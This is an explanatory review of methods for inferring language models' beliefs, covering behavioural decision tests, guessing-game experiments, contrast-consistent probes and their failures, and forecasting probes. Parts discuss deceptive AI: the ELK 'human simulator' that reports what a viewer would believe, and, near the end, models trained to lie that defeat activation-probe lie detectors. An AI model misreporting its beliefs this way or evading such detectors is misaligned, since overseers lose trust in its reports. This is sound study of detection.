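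If a model follows the instructions, the cutoff at which it acts should match the threshold it was given. Smolin and Wilder compared the two for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra, and found the closest match in GPT-5.6 Terra. The weaker models had different cutoffs for equivalent decisions and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same risk in another form.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that a weaker model can still have degrees of belief, although it may not hold them as probabilities or apply a stated rule to them correctly. Their data partly support this, since the weaker models' decisions still vary with *z*. They also note that rejecting a favourable bet isn't necessarily a mistake, because a risk-averse model would do the same.

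### What fixes the scale

If the evaluator sees the model's decisions but not its numerical answer, different beliefs can fit the same decisions. A model that believes the probability is 15% and screens from 20% upward will make the same choice as one that believes it is 35% and screens from 43%, because tripling the odds turns 15% into about 35% and 20% into about 43%. In general, every predicted choice stays the same if we multiply the log-odds of every belief by a positive number *s*, add a number *h*, and replace *k*ⱼ with *k*ⱼ/*s* and *c*ⱼ with *c*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ*h*/*s*.

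We can infer even less from the choices if the curves can have any rising shape. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (He, 2023) points out that one can then apply any rising transformation to the hidden trait and adjust the curves and the trait's distribution to match. The answers therefore determine the order of the cases but not the distances between them, as in Case 2. Exam statisticians choose a scale by convention, for instance by setting average ability to 0 and its variance to 1. This works for ability, which has no natural unit, but a convention cannot determine whether a belief is 15% or 35%.

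Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the numerical answer equals *z* on average. If the numerical answers have a common bias, that bias becomes part of the inferred belief. In the noise model of judgment with *d* = 0.1, for example, a belief of 5% produces an average report of 14%, so their method would infer a belief of 14%. Only one prompt in each domain asks for a number, so the whole scale depends on how the model responds to that prompt.

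The instructed thresholds partly test whether a model's stated probabilities distort its beliefs. Suppose a model reports a third of the odds it believes, so that it states 15% when it believes 35%, but still follows an instruction to screen when the probability is at least 20%. It would report a belief of 20% as about 8%, so it would seem to start screening at 8% on the inferred scale. GPT-5.6 Terra's cutoffs were fairly close to the instructed thresholds, which is evidence against a large distortion that affects only its numerical answers. Such a distortion can't fully explain the weaker models' behaviour, because it would move the cutoffs for equivalent decisions by the same amount.

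The check can't detect a tendency that all 16 answers share. If a model understates the risk in its reasoning and bases both its numbers and its decisions on that reasoning, the cutoffs will look correct. Similarly, *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), a study of country rankings on international exams, shows that a shift in a whole group's hidden trait can remain undetermined even after the usual conventions have fixed the scale. If a model gave lower numbers for women and was also less willing to screen them, the method would infer that it believes women are at lower risk. But the model might instead have a habit of playing down risk when it writes about women.

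### A model or one conversation

Inferring a belief, even perfectly, does not settle who or what holds it. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates, including the model, which is the trained network that all conversations share, and the *instance*, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes belief-like states to the thread of a conversation, which can continue when a different model takes over. Beckmann and Butlin favour the instance over the model and the thread, but think that a belief might instead belong to a persona, such as the helpful assistant a chatbot usually plays.

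Smolin and Wilder studied part of this question experimentally. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time. With 30 cases per domain, this gave 750 answers for each model in each domain.

Answers that followed the same reasoning resembled each other more than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. The reasoning explained about half of the variance within a case. This would happen, for example, if the standard deviation was ten percentage points both between the average answers for different pieces of reasoning and among the answers following each piece. In a further experiment, probability answers and decisions predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning, but they still had some predictive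 value when they followed different reasoning about the same case.

So the model seems to start each case with a general tendency, which its reasoning then moves up or down. Each of the 16 separate answers in the main experiment came with its own reasoning, so *z* probably describes the general tendency better than it describes the belief in any one conversation. An evaluator who wants to know what a model believes at a given point in a conversation should ask follow-up questions from that point.

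The reasoning text could produce the clustering without any hidden state in the instance, because every continuation is conditioned on it. If the text describes the patient's risk as "fairly low", later answers will tend to be low. The researchers could test this by inserting reasoning written by another model. If the answers clustered just as strongly, the content of the text would be enough to explain the clustering.

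The experiment also varied the reasoning while keeping the model's role the same. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that attributing beliefs to language models can be harder than attributing them to people or animals, because context easily changes the models' beliefs and they readily treat a description as an instruction to play a role.

### Secrets in a guessing game

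Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a stable state within a single conversation in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They used a version of Twenty Questions in which a model secretly chose one of ten numbers or one of ten named things, then answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they copied the conversation into a side branch and asked the model which item it had chosen. This question never appeared in the main conversation, so it couldn't affect later answers.

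The table gives results for four models, all since superseded, run without extended reasoning. The "changed" columns show the share of turns in which the choice named in the side branch changed. The "contradiction" columns show the share of games in which the model's public answers contradicted each other.

| Model | Changed, numbers | Changed, things | Contradiction, numbers | Contradiction, things |
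|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% | 3% |

In at least 95% of its games, each of these models changed the item it named in the side branch. GPT-4o did so even though it never contradicted itself in public.

The probable explanation is that the models never made a choice. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argued that a chatbot playing Twenty Questions doesn't commit to an object, but keeps a set of possible objects open and produces one when asked to reveal it. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains why. In a standard chat, the model processes the conversation so far at every turn, and anything it stores while doing so can be computed from that text, so there is no record of a choice it never wrote down.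 Some newer systems keep private reasoning between turns, and a model could keep its choice by writing it there. But when Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026, it contradicted itself in all five.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) offer a proof that a model can't always answer guesses correctly if it sees only the conversation. If two secret words fit the conversation so far but require different answers to the next guess, the model will respond in the same way whichever word is the secret, so it can't be right in both cases. The proof assumes that the secret could be either word. A model that always chose the same word after the same opening message could play consistently, because it could work out that word again at every turn.

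Beliefs about the world are more like that fixed word than like an arbitrary secret. A model can reassess the kidney patient in every session from the same description and training, and reach a similar answer without remembering anything. The guessing games therefore show only that these models don't keep arbitrary unwritten choices, so "lack of stable internal beliefs" describes the result too broadly.

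Luo and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to keep naming its original choice in the side branch. After training, the model changed its stated choice on 14% of turns, down from 37%, but its public answers still contradicted each other in every game. It had apparently learned to repeat its choice without using it to answer questions. Under the definition used here, a belief must help produce the model's answers, so a stable reply to "What did you choose?" is not enough to show one.

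### Whether prediction is evidence of belief

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A spreadsheet could add up points for age, diabetes and blood pressure, convert the total into a probability, print that probability on request, and recommend screening whenever it exceeds a threshold. That one number would predict all the spreadsheet's answers perfectly, but few people would say that the spreadsheet believes anything.

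Kocakir and Ugurdag give another example from the guessing games: a host with no secret number who, at each turn, picks a random number that fits all the earlier answers and replies as if it were the secret. They show that these games have exactly the same distribution as games with a real secret. A player who assumed the host had a fixed secret would therefore predict the answers as well as anyone could, but would be wrong about the host. An evaluator has an advantage over the player if they can branch the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues asked a model to reveal its word in one branch, and in other branches asked it to confirm or deny each of several words that fit the clues. Standard chat models of all sizes failed this test.

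Keeling and Street distinguish two meanings of "credence". Behaviourists use the word for a mathematical summary of someone's choices, while mentalists use it for a real mental state that helps to cause those choices. Smolin and Wilder's *z* fits the behaviourist meaning. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models usually intend the mentalist meaning, and that a model's abilities might come from statistical patterns in language rather than from such mental states.

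Smolin and Wilder reply that they are assessing whether talk of beliefs helps with prediction, and they leave the philosophical question open. They point out that their hidden number has simple relationships with several kinds of behaviour, meets conditions from decision theory, and predicts responses to new instructions and in new domains. An ordinary statistical predictor would need new examples to make those predictions. They think these results make it more likely that tests and training methods based on beliefs will work.

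This helps someone who wants to know whether a model's stated probability will predict its decisions, but it is less helpful for checking whether the model is honest. If a model gave all 16 answers as though the patient's risk were 5% when its internal estimate was 30%, Smolin and Wilder's method would infer 5% and predict the model's other answers well.

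## Using consistency to find beliefs in a model's activations

If a model misreports a belief in the same way in every answer, no analysis of the answers will recover the belief. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. The evaluator hopes that the activations hold the belief as it was before the reporting process distorted it.

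The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. Training one normally requires labelled examples. People can label easy statements as true or false, but the evaluator needs labels for what the model believes, which nobody has. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore trained probes without labels. They reasoned that if a model represents a statement as true, it must represent the statement's negation as false, and that few other features of its activations would follow this pattern.

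### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The evaluator runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between the "Yes" set of activations and the "No" set comes from the answer word itself. CCS removes this difference by subtracting each set's average from every activation in that set.

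The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Write *p*⁺ for its output on the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for its output on the "No" text. Training chooses the weights that minimise the average of this loss over all the questions:

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two outputs sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence and is small only when at least one output is close to 0. The second term wouldn't work alone, because a probe could minimize it by always giving 0. The table shows the loss for five pairs of outputs.

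| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The incoherent pair in the third row has a lower loss than the coherent pair in the second. Training pushes the outputs toward 0 and 1 no matter how unsure the model is, so a CCS probe can at best show which answer the model takes to be true, and can't distinguish a belief of 60% from one of 95%.

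The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the method can separate the questions into two groups but doesn't show which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They also suggest that conjunctions could identify the "yes" group without labels, presumably because "A and B" can't be true more often than A.

### Results on the models of 2022

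Burns and colleagues tested six language models, all since superseded, on ten datasets covering topics such as film reviews, news and common sense. One model had been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, the CCS probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option was chosen equally often, were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with the correct labels was right 83.7% of the time, so the activations contained more information about the right answers than CCS found.

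The more interesting test put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model was 82.1% without the misleading text and 83.8% with it. The text changed the model's answers without changing what the probe was reading, as one would expect if the probe had bypassed the reporting process. The result comes from a single model, though, and it compares the probe with the correct answers, not with the model's beliefs.

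### Any labelling of the questions fits

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that the CCS loss can't single out knowledge. For any rule *h* that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, a probe can output *h* for the "Yes" text and 1 − *h* for the "No" text. The two outputs always sum to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even if it answers "yes" exactly when the question has an even number of letters.

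The second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. It uses a corrected confidence term that treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0, because the original favours low outputs for no good reason. With this term, for any probe and any set of questions, replacing *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ on those questions only reverses the probe's answers to them but leaves the loss unchanged. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9 and is still 0.1 away from 1.

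The theorems don't imply that training will find such a probe. A weighted sum of activations may be unable to compute whether a question has an even number of letters. Which probe training finds depends on which features stand out in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that no argument guarantees that knowledge will be the one that does. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise notes that CCS's first step, subtracting the averages, removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

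### Probes that found something else

Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice. They tested CCS and two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In the first experiment, the model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and each text ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated texts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

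Both texts in a pair end with the same random word, so the word alone can't make a probe give them opposite outputs. The probe must have used activations that depend on both the word and the answer, such as a feature that is high when "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" appears with "Shed". The model evidently computes many such combinations, and a probe trained for consistency can learn any of them.

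The next experiment replaced the random word with the opinion of a character, Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the answer at the end repeated Alice's word, rather than her opinion itself. Both features flip when the answer changes, so consistency can't distinguish them.

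In a subtler version, the model sorted short texts by topic. The examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values. The other two methods mostly gave the correct topic.

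Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the correct answers were still in the activations. A version of Google's T5 model trained to follow instructions was also harder to mislead, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to have a clear effect. The experiments therefore show that the success of CCS depends on which feature happens to be prominent, not that it always fails. An evaluator who doesn't know the right answers can't check which feature that is.

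The consistency requirement may also have contributed little to the original results. Principal component analysis, one of the standard methods, ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. Its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would explain. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Emmons's calculation that principal component analysis was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

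### Probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann, whose four criteria for belief appeared in the first section, had already reached a similar conclusion in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They first trained probes on LLaMA 30B's activations, using plain statements labeled true or false about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The probes did well on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of six probes did worse than chance. This would happen if a probe mostly ignored the word "not". The results were still surprisingly poor after they added the unnegated versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

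They also trained CCS probes on pairs consisting of a simple statement and its negation. The loss was very low, between 0.002 and 0.004 for probes that used a weighted sum, but accuracy was only 53% to 56%. Accuracy can't fall below 50%, because the evaluator picks the better of two labellings. Some of the more flexible probes had learned which statement contained the negation, even though CCS tries to prevent this by subtracting the average activation separately for statements and negations.

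These failures fit Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that coherence alone can't isolate truth. Suppose a probe outputs the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed. For the negation, it outputs the probability that the statement is either false or not commonly believed. The two always sum to 1, so the probe passes a negation test without measuring truth. Requiring the probe to follow all the rules of probability would exclude some properties of this kind, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that many others besides truth would remain.

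They leave open whether models have beliefs and treat it as an empirical question that better probes could help to answer. A system trained only to predict text might track truth because doing so improves its predictions, just as an investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies.

### A reporter that simulates a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already described something other than truth that would pass far stricter tests. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan from the predicted videos. If a plan lets a robber tamper with the camera, the video may look fine even though the diamond is gone. To predict that video correctly, the system must represent the tampering in some form, so its developers train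 a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions about what the system knows.

Christiano and colleagues compare two possible reporters. The *direct translator* translates the system's own information about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and outputs that. The two give the same answers in training, which uses cases where people can tell what happened. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice. ARC, the research centre that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

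Suppose the system puts the chance that the diamond is still there at 2%, while a person watching the video would say 99%. The direct translator gives 2% for "the diamond is there" and 98% for its negation, and the human simulator gives 99% and 1%. Both pairs add up to 100%, so both are coherent. If the person it simulates reasons well, the human simulator will also pass every check on conjunctions and conditional probabilities, much like the coherent distortions of Case 3.

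Christiano and colleagues considered penalising inconsistency across many different situations. For example, two robberies might be nearly identical except that the tampering is obvious on camera in only one. A reporter that mentioned the tampering only in that case would look suspicious. But training could instead produce a reporter that merely looks consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is always possible, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth, though they call this argument far from conclusive. Looking consistent might take more computation than answering truthfully, in which case training that also penalised computation could favour the direct translator.

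Human incoherence gives the evaluator only limited help in detecting a human simulator. Real people's judgments are often incoherent, so a reporter that copied them exactly would fail some consistency tests. But a penalty for incoherence would reward the simulator for correcting the person's logical mistakes, and it could do that while still answering as if the video were accurate.

### More events and more probes

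A natural response is to require the probe's outputs to satisfy more rules of probability than the one for negation. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* shows how to do this. CCS's consistency term is twice the squared distance from the probe's two outputs to the nearest coherent pair. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the nearest pair is 0.85 and 0.15, so the term is 2 × (0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.01, as in the table. The evaluator can calculate the same distance for any number of related events, and so could train a probe on an event, its negation, and its combinations with other events together.

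The paper also suggests using several wordings of each statement and a separate probe for each of several layers. If all the outputs are close to a single probability distribution, we might say that the model has beliefs about those events. If not, the model may have no such beliefs, or the probes may have missed them. The paper proposes this method for language models but doesn't test it on them.

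The bill with three possible outcomes gives six statements about when it will pass: this year, later, never, this year or later, this year or never, and later or never. These form three pairs of a statement and its negation. A probe that answers only yes or no and has to respect negation can answer each pair in two ways, which allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sets of answers. Full coherence also requires exactly one of the three outcomes to be true, so it allows only three sets. This extra requirement would rule out most arbitrary rules, such as counting letters.

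But the three remaining views are that the bill will pass this year, later or never, and logic can't rule any of them out. If the probe can output probabilities, every distribution over the three outcomes remains possible. Questions about unrelated subjects, such as cats and arithmetic, have even fewer logical connections that could reveal an error. More logical constraints rule out incoherent answers, but they leave every coherent point of view, including those of a character or a simulated person.

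Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be a practical problem, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people should help a model predict text from the internet. Comparing layers may not solve it either. The probes they trained on Chinchilla had the same tendency to detect Alice's opinion at every layer they tried.

Uncertain beliefs raise a further difficulty. With more than two statements, it isn't obvious what should replace CCS's confidence term. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* notes that a replacement might not be needed if the distance comes from the logarithmic score and the probe's readings are slightly noisy. The expected penalty for incoherence is then roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. But this gives a probe that correctly reads a belief of 50% almost three times the penalty of one that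 reads 90%.

### Probabilities recovered from embeddings

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers. They gave Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, pairs of questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die and the probability of rolling anything else. For each question, they took the last token's embedding, meaning its activations in the final layer.

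The researchers then trained a network to compress each embedding into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The network also had to produce the complementary question's embedding when only the sign of the first number, *z*, was changed. They interpret *z* as the log-odds of the event, so the recovered probability is e^*z*/(1 + e^*z*). Changing the sign of *z* turns a probability of p into 1 − p, such as 80% into 20%. Training used neither the true probabilities nor the model's stated ones.

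The table shows the results for 480 new dice events.

| Method | Average distance from a sum of 1 | Correlation with true probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the complement step | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |

The recovered probabilities are much more coherent than the stated ones, and they are clearly related to the truth even though training used no labels. But they are no more accurate than the stated ones on new events, and dividing each pair of stated answers by its sum gives even better coherence. Removing the complement step hardly changes the correlation with the true probabilities, so the step, which mainly made the numbers coherent, seems to have contributed little to finding the information about probability.

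It also leaves the scale of the supposed belief undetermined. If *z* and −*z* represent complementary events, so do 2*z* and −2*z*, and the rest of the network could adjust to the change. The standard assumption in such networks is that each compressed number follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and this fixes the scale. About 95% of the values of *z* should then lie between −1.96 and 1.96, which corresponds to probabilities between 12% and 88%. That range comes from the method, so it isn't evidence of how confident Gemma is.

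The feature might not represent a probability. For example, it could detect the words "other than". Rolling one particular number is usually unlikely and rolling any other number is likely, so such a feature would flip between complementary questions and also correlate with the true probabilities. Questions about whether a total exceeds some number are a better test, and separate results for them would help.

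Probes trained with labels can also fail. A simple probe trained on the true probabilities matched them perfectly on the training questions, but on the new dice its outputs had a correlation of −0.13 with the true probabilities.

### Probes of forecasting models

Researchers can also train probes on forecasts whose outcomes are known. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model read several articles, reasoned in writing, named an outcome, and stated the probability that its answer was correct. The probe learned to predict from the activations during this reasoning whether the final answer would be correct. It therefore doesn't estimate the probability of a fixed event, and its training doesn't use consistency.

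The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model stated a probability of about 93% for an answer, the answer was right only 70% of the time. But the probe was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, it ranked the right one higher 75.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the stated probabilities.

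Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's overconfidence comes more from poor self-report than from poor self-knowledge. The calibration result for this model only weakly supports that conclusion, because the probe was trained on thousands of outcomes, and anyone with the same outcomes could have corrected the stated probabilities by reading 93% as 70%. In a separate test on mathematics problems, stated confidence corrected in this way was slightly better calibrated than the probe for one of the two models.

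The evidence from GLM-4.5-Air is better. Its probe also ranked answers better than its stated probabilities did, by about 11 percentage points after the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning revealed the final probability. Its activations therefore contained information about correctness that its stated probabilities lacked.

That information may not be a belief about the event. The 8-billion-parameter forecaster was right between 86% and 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. A probe that detected how directly the articles answered the question would predict correctness well, even if the model never used that feature to estimate how likely it was to be right.

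### Shifts that the written reasoning doesn't show

Sarfati and colleagues also removed one article at a time and compared the forecasts before and after. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. The probe's output still moved in these 107 cases, and in 78.5% of them it moved in the same direction as the stated probability.

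A second experiment added a misleading article to each of 489 questions. The model was swayed and openly cited the article in 81% of cases, and was swayed without mentioning it in 2.5%. Across both experiments, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the forecast's shift. The correlation for changes in the reasoning text was 0.215, but that figure covers only the removed articles.

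The low figure for the text is partly due to how the researchers measured change. They compared the words and character sequences in the two pieces of reasoning, so replacing "likely" with "unlikely" would count as almost no change. A model that no longer has an article also can't be expected to mention that it's missing. "Concealed" is therefore too strong a word for many of the 107 cases, although the probe did detect changes that the text comparison missed.

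In another experiment, the researchers made a larger version of the forecaster answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning block. The immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after full reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets of news questions. The model's stated confidence was almost the same with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by 1.9 percentage points. Much of the forecast was therefore fixed before the reasoning began, but on a third or more of the questions in each set, the most common answer after reasoning differed from the immediate one.

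### A belief or the answer about to be given

These results fit two accounts of what the probe detects. The model might form a belief about the event, which then produces both the activations and the forecast. Or the activations might encode the answer and the confidence that the model is about to write. In that case, the probe's output would also change whenever the forecast changed, even if the reasoning text stayed the same. Finding the signal before the reasoning starts doesn't rule out the second account, because a model can also plan its answer that early.

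Whether a probe reads a belief or a planned answer matters most when a model intends to say something it doesn't believe, and the forecasting experiments contain no such cases. One could test this by telling the forecaster to state half the probability it considers right. If the probe's output fell with the stated number, the probe would be reading the planned answer. If the output didn't change, the probe would be reading something that comes earlier. Changing the activations along the probe's direction would show whether they help produce the forecast, which is part of what makes a state a belief. But this alone wouldn't distinguish a belief from a planned answer, since both would affect what the model writes.

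*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports a test closer to the one needed. It used 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Cooney verified these beliefs in the models' written reasoning and showed that they carried over to new tasks. Cooney then tested whether four lie detectors could recognise the false statements. Two were probes of activations, one used token probabilities, and one was a language model that read the written reasoning.

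In a comparison of 31 ordinary models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the token-probability detector did much worse. Only the judge that read the reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when lies and honest statements counted equally. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

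The drop suggests that a probe can learn signs of lying on request that are missing when a model has been trained to lie. Cooney points out that the judge's success is also partly a result of the test's design, because the study included only beliefs that appeared in the written reasoning. To test whether a probe can find a belief that a model doesn't report, the evaluator must already know that belief from another source, and here that source was the model's own writing.
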